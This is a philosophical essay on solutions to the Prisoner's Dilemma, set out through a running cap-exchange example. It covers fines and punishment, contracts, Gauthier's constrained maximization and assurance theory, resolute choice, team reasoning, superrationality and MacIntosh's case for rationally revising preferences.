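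- It binds people who don't reflect. Hobbes admitted that his deduction of the laws of nature might seem too subtle for most people, who were too busy getting food or too negligent to follow it. To respond to a fine, they only have to know about it.
- It does not leave the cooperator open to exploitation. The fine won't compensate Bill if Rose defects anyway, but it takes away her reason to do so.

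A distaste for defection can give a player the same incentive to cooperate as the fine does, but it leaves him much more open to exploitation. Suppose Bill alone acquires a distaste of 2 for every defection. He then gives his cap away whatever Rose does. Rose still has her original utilities, so she keeps her own cap and ends up with both. Bill gets 0, when he could have had 1 by keeping his original utilities.

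MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, raises this problem for preferences that the economist Amartya Sen had described, under which an agent would rather cooperate whatever the other does. If Rose hasn't acquired these preferences, she can exploit Bill once he has. If she has, Bill would do better by his original utilities to stay unconverted and exploit her. The choice of whether to convert therefore has the same payoffs as the working matrix, and neither of them has a reason to go first. A fine avoids this problem because it applies to both of them at once.

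Binmore emphasizes the problem of people who don't reflect. He says that economists who design institutions follow Hobbes and David Hume in assuming that knaves will eventually exploit any loophole. He thinks public services would soon run short of money if the tax authority stopped its audits. On this view, even if many taxpayers had a conscience, the honest ones would learn to cheat from the others. This prediction is about large, fairly anonymous groups, and it is less convincing for two people who know each other well.

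### Is a changed game a solution?

Binmore also has a more basic objection to escaping the dilemma through new preferences. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma "trivial" and the attempts to refute it fallacious. Lehtinen reconstructs the argument from several of Binmore's books. Bill's matrix has a 6 above the 5 because Bill would keep both caps if he knew that Rose was giving hers. It has a 1 above the 0 because he would also keep his cap if he knew that she was keeping hers. If Bill is consistent, he keeps his cap whatever he guesses about her. So if he gives it away, these were not his payoffs and he was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who cooperates because he dislikes betrayal is playing a different, easier game, so his cooperation doesn't solve the original problem.

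Even Lehtinen, who denies that choices define payoffs, agrees that if someone cooperates in a supposed Prisoner's Dilemma, the matrix can't have fully described that person's motives and constraints. Theorists should include all of a player's motives, such as any distaste Bill has, in the payoffs when they build a model, and not change them during the analysis.

However, fines change the game too. Mintoff points out that the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma excludes effective coercion just as it excludes strong benevolence, since with either one it would no longer be true that defecting is better whatever the other person does. If a solution has to leave the game unchanged, then neither Hobbes's sovereign nor Bill's conscience is a solution. But few people would deny that a government that ends a civil war has solved a problem.

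That reply only gives the fine and the distaste equal standing. A better reply is that the original utilities define the dilemma, and the question is whether they give Bill a reason to change. By those utilities, he prefers 5 to 1. They favour defecting when he can't affect Rose's choice, but MacIntosh argues that they favour changing his preferences when the change would alter what she does. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) makes this argument about situations in which an agent's basis for choosing affects how other people choose.

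This reply is compatible with the rule against changing payoffs during an analysis. A theorist can treat Bill's change of utilities as an earlier move in a larger game and judge every outcome of that game by his original utilities. Binmore is then right that a Bill who cooperates is no longer playing the game in the working matrix, but he hasn't shown that Bill had no reason to change his utilities.

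Binmore's other argument is harder to answer. He denies that people can reliably show one another what they are disposed to do, and points to newspaper reports of successful deceit. If Rose can't tell whether Bill has changed, his change gives her no reason to treat him differently, but she can know that the fine applies to him without knowing anything about his character.

### Who punishes the defector?

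So far an official has been fining people without lowering anyone else's payoff. Suppose instead that Bill has to punish Rose himself, and that lowering her payoff by 2 would lower his own by 0.5. Rose keeps both caps, which leaves him with 0. Punishing her would leave him with −0.5 and wouldn't get him a cap. If they will never meet again and nobody else is watching, he has no reason to punish her under his original utilities. Rose can work this out in advance, so his threat doesn't deter her.

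Hiring a watchman replaces one social dilemma with another, that of paying for punishment. Theorists call this the second-order problem. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, each payment of 1 buys a hundredth of the watchman's time and raises everyone's expected payoff by 0.04. If all pay, each villager gains 4 for a payment of 1. But a villager gets back only 0.04 from his own payment, so he does better by not paying, whatever the others do. The village could fine people who don't pay, but then somebody would have to pay for collecting the fines.

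Hobbes faces the same difficulty. As Mintoff remarks, he notoriously has trouble explaining how people who act only for their own best outcome would give up their right to use force. The ecologist Garrett Hardin's remedy for overgrazed pastures, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", has this problem too, because a herdsman may agree that someone should punish offenders and still prefer to leave the work to his neighbours.

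Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment*, acknowledges that punishing requires a sacrifice, which makes it a kind of cooperation. His model has 200 players, roughly the number of countries in the world, because he has climate change in mind. Each cooperator has a fixed capacity to punish, and in the simplest version the cooperators spread their total capacity evenly over all defectors. If each cooperator's capacity is 0.4 and 190 players cooperate, each of the 10 defectors suffers a punishment of 7.6, far more than the 1 needed to make even the most reluctant player cooperate. If only 10 cooperate, each of the 190 defectors suffers about 0.02. Punishment can therefore preserve cooperation much more easily than it can start it.

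Johnson's solution is to put the players in a line, from most to least willing to cooperate, and to hold a defector at fault only if the player just ahead is cooperating. If the first 10 cooperate, the eleventh is the only one at fault and faces the full punishment of 4. Once the eleventh starts cooperating, the twelfth faces that punishment instead. In Johnson's simulations, cooperation spread down the line at levels of punishment too low to start it when cooperators punished every defector equally.

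This greatly reduces the punishment a group needs, but it doesn't explain why anyone punishes. The model assumes that cooperators punish and that defectors never retaliate. It also gives the first player in line a slight inclination to cooperate from the start. Johnson correctly notes that people and governments often punish even when it leaves them worse off, but enforcement in this model then depends on a motive that the original utilities don't supply. Experiments on punishment provide evidence about how common that motive is.

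### Repeated play

If Bill and Rose keep meeting, they may not need a separate motive to punish. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *r* that they will have another, and that each follows a simple rule: cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. By defecting today, Bill gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later exchange. The expected number of later exchanges is *r*/(1 − *r*), so he does better to cooperate when

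4*r*/(1 − *r*) > 1,

that is, when *r* exceeds 1/5.

Rose gives up nothing extra by carrying out the punishment, because once she expects Bill to defect, defecting gets her 1 instead of 0. This removes the second-order problem for the pair without changing their utilities. Hobbes made a similar argument when he told the Foole that he could lose his future allies.

Binmore explains much everyday cooperation with the folk theorem, the general result behind the example. In a game that people repeat indefinitely, strategies that punish defectors can sustain cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's account of *harambee*, the Orma people's system of village collections for projects such as schools in East Africa. The villagers strictly enforce contributions themselves, but national or cross-regional collections tend to be corrupt.

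That contrast fits the limits of the theory. Rose can punish Bill by withholding her cap from him alone, but a villager who punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing to the school also hurts everyone who paid. People in large groups may not know who defected, or may never meet that person again. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. And if both players know which exchange will be the last, they will defect in it whatever has happened before, because they have no future exchanges to protect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the exchange before it, and so on back to the first.

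### Contracts signed in advance

People who will meet only once could agree beforehand to cooperate, but their contract would have to penalize breaking the agreement. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a volume of essays for the philosopher David Gauthier, gives the example of parents who buy ever larger cars to protect their children from other parents' large cars. All the parents would be better off if they could commit to small cars, but "none can commit".

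Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, studies contracts in which players agree to lose some of their own utility if they defect. In his example, two suspects each serve one year if both keep silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Before the interrogation, they sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Without the contract, confessing saves a suspect one year if the other keeps silent and five if the other confesses. The six extra years outweigh either saving, so silence becomes the dominant strategy and neither suspect serves the extra time.

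Fligler's general rule is that the loss must exceed the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do. In the exchange of caps that gain is always 1, so a loss of 2 is enough. Under earlier proposals, players paid one another instead. Fligler argues that such schemes are hard to extend to larger groups, because they must specify how every payment is divided. He proves that with losing contracts, cooperation in a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma can withstand even groups that plan to defect together and share the proceeds.

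But whether Bill would sign depends largely on whether the contract binds a person who signs alone. If it does, a lone signer will cooperate and the other player will exploit him, so the choice whether to sign has the same payoffs as the working matrix. Fligler's remedy is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Then, if Rose signs, Bill gets 5 by signing and 1 by refusing. If she refuses, he gets 1 either way. Fligler calls signing strictly dominant, but in the exchange of caps this tie makes it only weakly dominant. The clause ensures that the contract binds both players or neither, much as the official fined both at once. A person who changes his utilities on his own has no such protection unless his change can depend on the other person's.

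Someone must still impose the loss that the contract specifies. Fligler assumes that the contract is irrevocable. If Bill and Rose each leave something worth 2 with a notary, to be destroyed if its owner defects, the notary must be willing to destroy it and must resist bribes to hand it back. A court could punish a dishonest notary, but the court needs funds and honest judges. This difficulty may be small in a country with working courts, but it is serious in Hobbes's state of nature, where the parties would need the contract most.

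## The case for changing how one chooses and keeping one's preferences

Bill and Rose would not need a notary if each could rely on the other's word. From 1975 onwards, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people can give and keep their word without a penalty and without changing what they want. He blamed their failure to do so on the mistaken idea that a rational person always picks the act with the best consequences from that point on. Other writers blame a different mistake, but they share his aim of getting from 1, 1 to 5, 5 without altering any number in the working matrix.

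### The disposition that pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the highest expected utility by its present preferences. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even though defecting would have higher expected utility. For cases like the exchange of caps, Mintoff reduces Gauthier's long definition to a simple rule: cooperate if and only if the expected utility of cooperating is higher than that of mutual defection. If *q* is again the probability that Rose cooperates, this means 5*q* > 1. Bill therefore gives his cap away when he thinks she is more than 20 per cent likely to give hers, even though he knows that keeping it would be worth 5*q* + 1 and giving it away only 5*q*.

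Gauthier first asks which kind of agent it is better to be. Suppose that people can see each other's dispositions, and let *m* be the probability that Rose is a constrained maximizer. If Bill is a straightforward maximizer, she will defect whichever kind she is, and he will get 1. If he is a constrained maximizer, he will get 5 if she is one too and 1 if she isn't, which is worth

5*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + 4*m*.

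This is more than 1 as long as there is any chance that Rose is a constrained maximizer, so Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be one. (He has a separate calculation for people who can only partly read each other.) He then argues that if it is rational to be disposed to cooperate in certain circumstances, it is rational to cooperate when those circumstances arise.

Mintoff finds two faults in the argument for the disposition. First, Gauthier treats *m* as fixed, although Rose is choosing her disposition for the same reasons as Bill and must think about what he will choose. Second, two constrained maximizers may fail to cooperate even if they can see each other's dispositions. Each will cooperate if he or she expects the other to, but knowing this about each other doesn't give either of them that expectation, so each may wait for the other.

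The definition is hard to repair. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested that constrained maximizers look for people who are ready to return cooperation they have already received. But Rose might be trustworthy without being trusting. She would always return a favour, but when both have to choose at once, she keeps her cap for fear that Bill will keep his. If Bill followed Campbell's rule, he would give Rose his cap even though he knew she would not give him hers. Mintoff still thinks that Gauthier's basic idea is sound and that a better argument can avoid both faults. The waiting problem also disappears if Rose moves first and Bill sees what she does.

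MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarizes Gauthier's official position as the view that the disposition constrains Bill's pursuit of his preferences without changing them. Bill still behaves exactly as he would if he had acquired a distaste of 5 for betraying a cooperator, which gives the same threshold of 20 per cent. Anyone who defines utility by behaviour would therefore have to say that Gauthier has changed Bill's utilities. Hausman separates preference from choice, so on his view the two cases differ. As a constrained maximizer, Bill would still be glad to end up with both caps by accident, but he would not be if he had the distaste.

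### The deterrence paradox

Many critics accept that the constrained disposition may be worth having but deny that this makes it rational to act on it. One of them, Gregory Kavka, had already distinguished having such a disposition from acting on it in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagines a defender who sincerely threatens to retaliate if someone commits an offence. Retaliation might be morally wrong, perhaps because it would seriously harm bystanders, but the intention to retaliate may be what prevents the offence.

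MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, states the problem in terms of rationality. The head of a superpower wants to minimize harm to everyone. An enemy is likely to attack, and can tell a real intention to retaliate from a bluff. Suppose that an attack would do 100 units of harm, retaliation would add another 100, and a sincere intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected harm is 90 without the intention and 10 with it (5 per cent of 200), so the leader has a good reason to form the intention. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating prevents nothing and adds 100 units of the harm that the leader most wants to avoid.

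Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepted that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it. He mentions two ways to avoid this conclusion. The philosopher Anthony Kenny concluded that it is wrong to form the intention, while Gauthier, in a 1984 paper on deterrence, concluded that it is right to carry it out.

Gauthier couldn't make sense of Lewis's position. He asked how the leader can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliating would be irrational. According to Mintoff, Kavka answered that people can't form such an intention and remain rational, but they can expose themselves to influences that make them irrational in the required way. Gauthier also argued that a fully rational agent assesses the largest possible stretches of conduct and judges each act by the policy it belongs to. Kavka saw some merit in this, since plans save effort and make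 coordination easier. But he thought a rational agent would still reconsider a plan when a great deal was at stake and the plan could no longer achieve its purpose.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives a starker case. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that one could reasonably expect to be best, it is rational to refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

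These cases matter for social dilemmas because Gauthier used the same principle to justify both retaliation and cooperation. Once Rose has handed over her cap, Bill also acts against his present preferences if he gives her his in return. Gauthier defends this on the grounds that Bill benefited from being disposed to do it. Some readers therefore took the result about retaliation to refute the result about cooperation.

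### Better than never having promised

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, presents a new theory that separates changing how one chooses from changing one's preferences. His main example comes from David Hume. Two farmers will each do better harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops are ready next week and the other's a week later, so the first needs help before he can return it. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. He is also a poor liar. His neighbour will help only if he sincerely assures him that he will help in return, and he can't sincerely promise what he believes he will have good reason not to do.

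On Gauthier's new test, once his neighbour has helped him, the farmer should compare how well his life will go if he keeps his assurance with how well it would have gone if he had never given one. If keeping it leaves him at least as well off, he should choose only among acts that he could have intended when he gave the assurance. If keeping it leaves him worse off, the assurance was foolish, and he should do whatever is now best.

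In the exchange of caps, suppose Rose moves first, relying on Bill's promise. Bill gets 5 by keeping the promise and would have had 1 if he hadn't made it, so he should keep it. The 6 he could get by cheating isn't part of the comparison, because he could not have made a sincere promise while intending to cheat.

Gauthier first considered two simpler rules. The first required people to keep every commitment, so a man who had rashly agreed to an unimportant meeting would have to attend even if he needed the time to prepare for an important interview. The second required them to keep only the commitments that had been rational to make. A buyer could then offer $100 for something he should have known the owner would sell for $50, take it, and refuse to pay because his offer had been a mistake. Nobody who knew he reasoned this way would trade with him. The final rule requires him to pay if the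 thing is worth $100 to him, since paying leaves him no worse off than if he had made no offer.

The theory applies to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich donor will pay a person a million dollars at midnight if he believes that she then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The donor is very good at detecting intentions, and what she does in the morning won't affect the payment. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink the toxin once she had the money. Gauthier thinks it is rational, because she would be better off with the money and the illness than with neither, and she could not have formed the intention if she had expected to change her mind.

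He points out that for a million dollars it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into one's mouth. Simply deciding to drink it is less trouble. The ability to make such a decision is therefore valuable, but a critic can accept that and still deny that drinking the toxin is rational the next morning.

Threats usually fail the new test. One of Gauthier's farmers threatens to let a shared lane decay if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer with no usable lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it. Nuclear retaliation fails for the same reason, and Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of it.

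The new test also rules out some promises. MacIntosh describes a dilemma in which the other person is 80 per cent likely to cooperate first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. In the exchange of caps, such a commitment is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to Bill, and he would get 1 without it. But if he is unlucky, he will have to give his cap to a Rose who has kept hers, and he will end up with 0. The table sets out what each theory tells an agent to do at the moment of action:

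| Situation | 1984 theory | 1994 theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rose has given her cap because of Bill's promise | Give her the other cap | Give her the other cap |
| The donor has paid the million dollars | Drink the toxin | Drink the toxin |
| The enemy has attacked despite the threat | Retaliate | Do not retaliate |
| Rose has kept her cap, though Bill's commitment made her 80 per cent likely to give it | Give her the other cap | Keep it |

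Under the 1994 theory, Bill can't sincerely make the promise because he knows beforehand that he would have no reason to keep it if he were unlucky. If he had to act before finding out what Rose had done, however, he would still expect 4 from keeping the promise, and the promise would pass the theory's test. He can therefore gain from a risky promise only if he doesn't learn how it turned out before he has to act.

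Gauthier partly solves this problem by applying the test to policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Bill could likewise make a policy of risky promises. If eight out of ten succeed, he gets 40 in total instead of the 10 he would have had without the policy, so he can rationally keep the two that failed. But no policy can justify a threat that would lose more when carried out than the policy could ever gain, such as a threat to start a nuclear war. Applying the test to policies also doesn't solve the problem for a single risky promise.

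MacIntosh objects that refusing to threaten does not make one's life go best. In the numerical example, the leader who can't threaten faces an expected harm of 90 instead of 10. He also argues that the 1994 theory gives conflicting advice. Under that theory, the leader should arrange to become someone who intends to retaliate, for example by undergoing brainwashing, because not doing so would damage the leader's aims. But the leader would then have an intention that the theory forbids. Gauthier could allow the brainwashing and call the retaliation irrational, but he would then be repeating Lewis's split verdict.

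### The reversion problem

A more general objection applies even when nobody makes a threat. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that if a disposition is rational because it pays, it stops being rational once it has done its work. In the exchange of caps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rose will examine Bill's character before she chooses, and she will cooperate only if she finds that he is a constrained maximizer. It therefore pays Bill to become one.
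2. Rose sees that he is one, and makes her choice.
3. Bill's disposition can no longer influence her. The only effect it can still have is to make him give up his cap, which costs him 1 whatever she has done.
4. It now pays Bill to drop the disposition and become a straightforward maximizer.
5. If the rational act is the one that expresses the disposition it pays to have, Bill should defect.
6. Rose can work this out in advance. She therefore has no reason to cooperate with him, and they both get 1.

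Bill doesn't discover anything unexpected along the way. He always knew what his disposition could do, but Rose has now made her choice, so his disposition can no longer affect it.

Gauthier might answer that Bill should adopt a disposition he can't drop. MacIntosh agrees that this would benefit Bill and that two people with irrevocable dispositions would cooperate. But the principle that supports adopting the disposition also supports dropping it after Rose has chosen. If Bill can't drop it, he cooperates only because the disposition forces him to, not because cooperating is rational. MacIntosh considers the objection that rationality can't require the impossible. He replies that Gauthier's principle does require it, and that this is his complaint against the principle.

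Another answer is that Bill should act on the disposition that is best overall. Committing himself and then cooperating gets him 5, but being the kind of person who reverts gets him only 1. MacIntosh replies that "overall" means from now on, and circumstances change. Before Rose chooses, the best disposition from then on is a cooperative one that Bill will not revoke, but after she has chosen, it is a disposition to defect. He replies similarly to the suggestion that Bill must honour any commitment he had to make to gain an earlier advantage. Once Rose has chosen, Bill has to commit himself to defecting to gain a further advantage.

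In his 2013 paper, MacIntosh extends the objection to the 1994 theory. After Rose gives up her cap, Bill would do better to form and carry out an intention to defect than never to form it, so MacIntosh thinks this new intention passes Gauthier's test.

A defender of the 1994 theory has a good answer to this extension. As long as Bill's promise leaves him better off than no promise would have, Gauthier limits him to acts that he could have intended when he made it. Bill could not have promised sincerely while planning to form an intention to break the promise later, so he may not form that intention. Gauthier adds that people can't make such a commitment if they intend to go on treating breaking it as an option. A defender can also reject MacIntosh's reading of "overall". Bill was choosing between whole courses of action, and promising sincerely in order to cheat later was never a course he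 could choose. Since Rose has done what he hoped, he has learned nothing that makes his course look like a mistake.

But it isn't clear why Bill should care about that now. By his own preferences 6 is still better than 5, and he can no longer lose the cap that Rose gave him. MacIntosh thinks Bill's desires will give him reason to defect for as long as he has them, and concludes that he has to change them. Gauthier thinks a method of deliberation can't be the right one if it predictably leaves people with 1 when another method would get them 5. He concedes that it isn't formally inconsistent to say that rational deliberation sometimes defeats itself. His own theory is also partly self-defeating, since it prevents people from making some threats and promises that would have helped them.

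The reversion problem therefore seems to refute the principle that one should act on whatever disposition is beneficial to have. It does not refute the 1994 theory, but it shows how heavily that theory depends on Gauthier's test. Someone who believes that only future consequences can give reasons will not accept the test, and the benefits of accepting it won't persuade him that it is true.

### Resolute choice and ranked rankings

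Edward McClennen defended a similar view, which he called resolute choice, most fully in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts a resolute chooser with a sophisticated one, who predicts what he will want at each stage and rejects any plan he would later abandon. Suppose Rose moves first and can predict how Bill will respond. A sophisticated Bill foresees that he would keep both caps, so he cannot credibly offer her his own and ends up with 1. A resolute Bill plans to give his cap in return, does so because he adopted that plan, and gets 5. McClennen argues on practical grounds that a resolute person does better by the preferences he started with.

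It is less clear that resolute choice leaves utilities unchanged. McClennen thinks that adopting a plan can affect what an agent prefers to do when the time comes. If Bill now prefers the act of giving, but two caps would still be worth 6 to him, his utilities are the same and he faces the reversion problem. If having two caps through a broken resolution is now worth less to him, his utilities have changed. MacIntosh, who wants preferences to change, says that one can read his theory partly as an elaboration and defence of a 1988 paper by McClennen.

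Sen kept preference and choice further apart. In *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), he suggested that people can rank whole rankings of outcomes, for instance by how moral they are. Bill might then compare his own ranking with two others:

| Ranking | Bill's order of outcomes, best first |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Only he defects; both cooperate; both defect; only he cooperates |
| Assurance | Both cooperate; only he defects; both defect; only he cooperates |
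| Other-regarding | Both cooperate; only he cooperates; only he defects; both defect |

Sen ranked these preference orderings from most to least moral, with the other-regarding one first and the Prisoner's Dilemma one last. He pointed out that if both people acted as if they had other-regarding preferences, both would do better even by their real preferences. Acting as if they had Assurance preferences would have the same effect if each trusted the other to cooperate.

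That trust matters because a distaste for betrayal produces the assurance ranking, so Bill's choice again depends on what he expects Rose to do. In MacIntosh's example, the four outcomes are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10. If Rose is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating and defecting each have an expected value of 25 for Bill, so the ranking gives him no reason to choose one over the other. The other-regarding ranking does, but it lets Rose exploit him.

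By definition, a person who acts as if they had other preferences keeps their real ones. Bill still needs a reason to act on a ranking that isn't his. If he does so because he wants to act on a more moral ranking, then a utility function in Hausman's sense should already include that desire, and the working matrix never described him accurately. If he has no such desire, he has no obvious reason to give up 1.

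### Reasoning as a team

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that Bill and Rose should each ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Each would then find the best combination of acts for the two of them and do his or her part in it. If they judge a combination by its total payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 10, lone defection 6 and mutual defection 2, so both should give away their caps.

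Choosing this way differs from caring more about the other person, as a simpler game shows. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if both choose A, both get 1 if both choose B, and they get nothing if they choose differently. Their interests already coincide, so making them care more about each other would change nothing. Yet each has a reason to choose A only if he expects the other to choose A, and would do better with B if he expected B. Ordinary game theory therefore counts both choosing A and both choosing B as equilibria, whereas players who ask what they should do together choose A immediately.

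In the exchange of caps, however, team reasoning also needs a measure of what is good for the pair. Bill's personal utilities can stay the same, with lone defection still at the top, because he no longer uses them to decide. He acts on the pair's ranking instead, which doesn't put lone defection first. A critic might reply that if Bill acts for the good of the pair, he must care about it, and his utilities should include this concern. The simpler game is a good answer to the claim that team reasoning is always just a change of utilities, but it doesn't prove that no such change occurs in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

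People who don't reason as a team can exploit someone who does, if he looks only at the total. If Rose keeps her cap, Bill can still raise the total from 2 to 6 by giving her his. Sugden avoids this by requiring each person to have reason to believe that the others are also reasoning as members of the team. Bacharach emphasized that whether people think of themselves as a team depends on how they see the situation, and he did not claim that rationality requires them to do so. Reasoning can therefore lead Bill to cooperate once he thinks of himself and Rose as "we", but it may not lead him to think that way.

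### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter published a solution in *Scientific American* in 1983 that requires no promises, plans or teams. Bill and Rose face the same problem, so if both are perfectly rational, they should reach the same answer and either both cooperate or both defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so Hofstadter concludes that they should cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality. Anatol Rapoport had made a similar argument earlier.

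The argument doesn't need perfect similarity. Let *a* be the probability that Rose cooperates if Bill does, and *b* the probability that she cooperates if he defects. These probabilities can differ even if Bill has no influence over her, because his own choice may be evidence of how someone like him will choose. If he uses them to calculate expected utility, cooperating is worth 5*a*, and defecting is worth

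6*b* + 1·(1 − *b*) = 5*b* + 1.

Cooperating is therefore better when 5*a* > 5*b* + 1, which means that

*a* − *b* > 1/5.

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters:

| Rose cooperates if Bill does (*a*) | Rose cooperates if Bill defects (*b*) | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

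Bill should cooperate in the last row, even though Rose will probably defect, because she is even more likely to defect if he does. He should defect in the third row, even though she will probably cooperate. When Bill's choice is no evidence about Rose's, *a* and *b* both equal *q*, and the usual argument for defecting applies.

Evidential decision theorists, who follow Jeffrey in weighting outcomes by how probable they are given the act, accept this calculation. Causal decision theorists reject it because they judge an act only by what it causes, and Bill's cooperation doesn't cause Rose's. On their view, if Bill gave his cap away, he would lose 1 and gain only evidence that Rose cooperates too.

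Binmore's objection is that the argument removes two of the four outcomes by assumption. If Bill can choose only between both cooperating and both defecting, the pair are in effect making one decision together. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, try to meet it by letting players randomize. Both players choose the same probability of cooperating, but chance may still give them different acts. If that probability is *p*, the expected payoff to each in the exchange of caps is

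5*p*² + 6*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 4*p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1. Full cooperation is the solution whenever the lone defector gets no more than twice the payoff of mutual cooperation, provided that the lone cooperator gets 0. If lone defection were worth 20 instead of 6, each player would do best to cooperate with a probability of about 0.64. They would then average about 6.8 each, because the occasional 20 makes up for the occasional 0.

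This brings back the missing outcomes but not the missing choices, since Bill still can't choose a probability that differs from Rose's. The symmetry of the game doesn't justify that restriction by itself, because if rationality requires defecting, two rational players will still choose alike and both defect. To justify cooperating, Bill must also assume that Rose would have chosen differently if he had, or accept that evidence about her choice is reason enough to cooperate.

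Of all the proposals, superrationality most clearly leaves utilities unchanged. Bill uses all four numbers in the working matrix as they are, and he never acts against the result. But his choice and Rose's must be strongly enough connected, as they might be for two people who have thought through the same argument in the same way. Between strangers who decide by different habits, the difference between *a* and *b* could easily be less than 1/5, and then even an evidential decision theorist would keep the cap.

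## The case that reason requires changing one's preferences

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier tried to repair the wrong part of the theory, and that Bill should ask whether it is rational to keep his preferences rather than look for a reason to act against them. In papers from 1991 to 2013, MacIntosh argued that keeping one's preferences is sometimes irrational, and that reason then requires a person to change them.

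### A test for preferences

Wanting something can keep a person from getting it. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, gives the example of people who will respect you only once they see that you don't really want their respect. He calls the formal versions paradoxical choice situations, in which, by your present preferences, you would gain from intending an act but not from doing it. Kavka's toxin puzzle is one, because the donor pays you for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not you drink it. A Prisoner's Dilemma is another if the players can read each other's intentions before they act.

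Philosophers already accepted that preferences can change for a reason. Someone who wants to get into graduate school should come to want good grades, because they would help. Someone who loves Fellini's films and learns that he made a certain film should come to want to see it. MacIntosh adds that a person can also have reason to adopt a preference because having it may itself bring about something they already want, even if the thing preferred would not.

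His test is that a set of preferences P is rational only if there is no other set, P\*, such that having P\* is more likely than having P to bring about what P aims at, in P's own order of preference. He calls a set that passes self-maximizing. In terms of utilities, let *u* be Bill's original utility function, and let *E*ᵤ(*v*) be the expected value, measured by *u*, of what will happen if Bill has the utility function *v*. Then *u* passes the test only if

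*E*ᵤ(*u*) ≥ *E*ᵤ(*v*) for every *v* that he could have instead.

If some *v* does better, Bill should adopt the one that does best. In ordinary decision theory, a person's ends are given, and the rational act is the one that best serves them. MacIntosh applies the same rule to the ends themselves, judging them by how well adopting them would serve the person's current ends.

Having a preference usually makes the preferred outcome more likely, because people go after what they like. A person who likes chocolate, for example, is more likely to end up with chocolate than if she liked something else. In MacIntosh's cases, having the preference makes the outcome less likely, because other people react to the preference in ways that hinder the outcome more than the person's own efforts help.

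This makes the test a candidate for a law of rational utility change. It determines new utilities from old ones and from beliefs about what would follow from having different utilities, much as conditioning determines new beliefs. Unlike the models of Bradley and Hansson, it selects the change as well as carrying it out. It also excludes changes that Strohmaier and Messerli's rule allowed. For example, if years of mutual defection tempt Bill to want Rose to lose, he has no reason to give in, because the spite would gain him nothing as measured by *u*.

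In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh considers the objection that a person free to choose preferences would choose ones that are easy to satisfy. MacIntosh answers that this misunderstands utility, which measures what a person prefers and is not something to accumulate. Bill could come to adore mutual defection and value it at 100, but he decides whether to change using his original function, which values it at 1.

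Kavka, who refereed MacIntosh's 1992 paper, raised a different problem. If a preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, and the earlier one needs the same kind of justification, it isn't clear why any of them should matter to us. MacIntosh replies that a person's first preferences need no justification, since having a basic preference for something simply means caring whether it happens. A child born liking chocolate and a child born disliking it may both keep their tastes, as long as changing those tastes wouldn't serve them better.

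That answer seems right, but it means that the law doesn't constrain a person's initial preferences. Under MacIntosh's test, someone with cruel preferences should adopt whatever new preferences would best serve the cruel ones. Conditioning has a similar limit, since it can lead from absurd initial beliefs to other absurd beliefs. But people who start with different beliefs often come to agree after conditioning on a lot of shared evidence, and nothing in MacIntosh's test has a similar effect on preferences.

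### Marbles and toxin

The 1993 paper illustrates the test with two cases. In both, one person has many marbles and is tired of guarding them, while another has none and wants as many as possible. In the first case, the owner offers the other person five marbles if that person comes to want exactly five and so won't steal more. In the second, the owner will hand over five only if the other person comes to hate marbles, and will then force that person to take them.

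| | Marbles if he still wants as many as possible | Marbles if he changes | Does he then want what he gets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He must come to want exactly five** | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| **He must come to hate marbles** | 0 | 5 | No |

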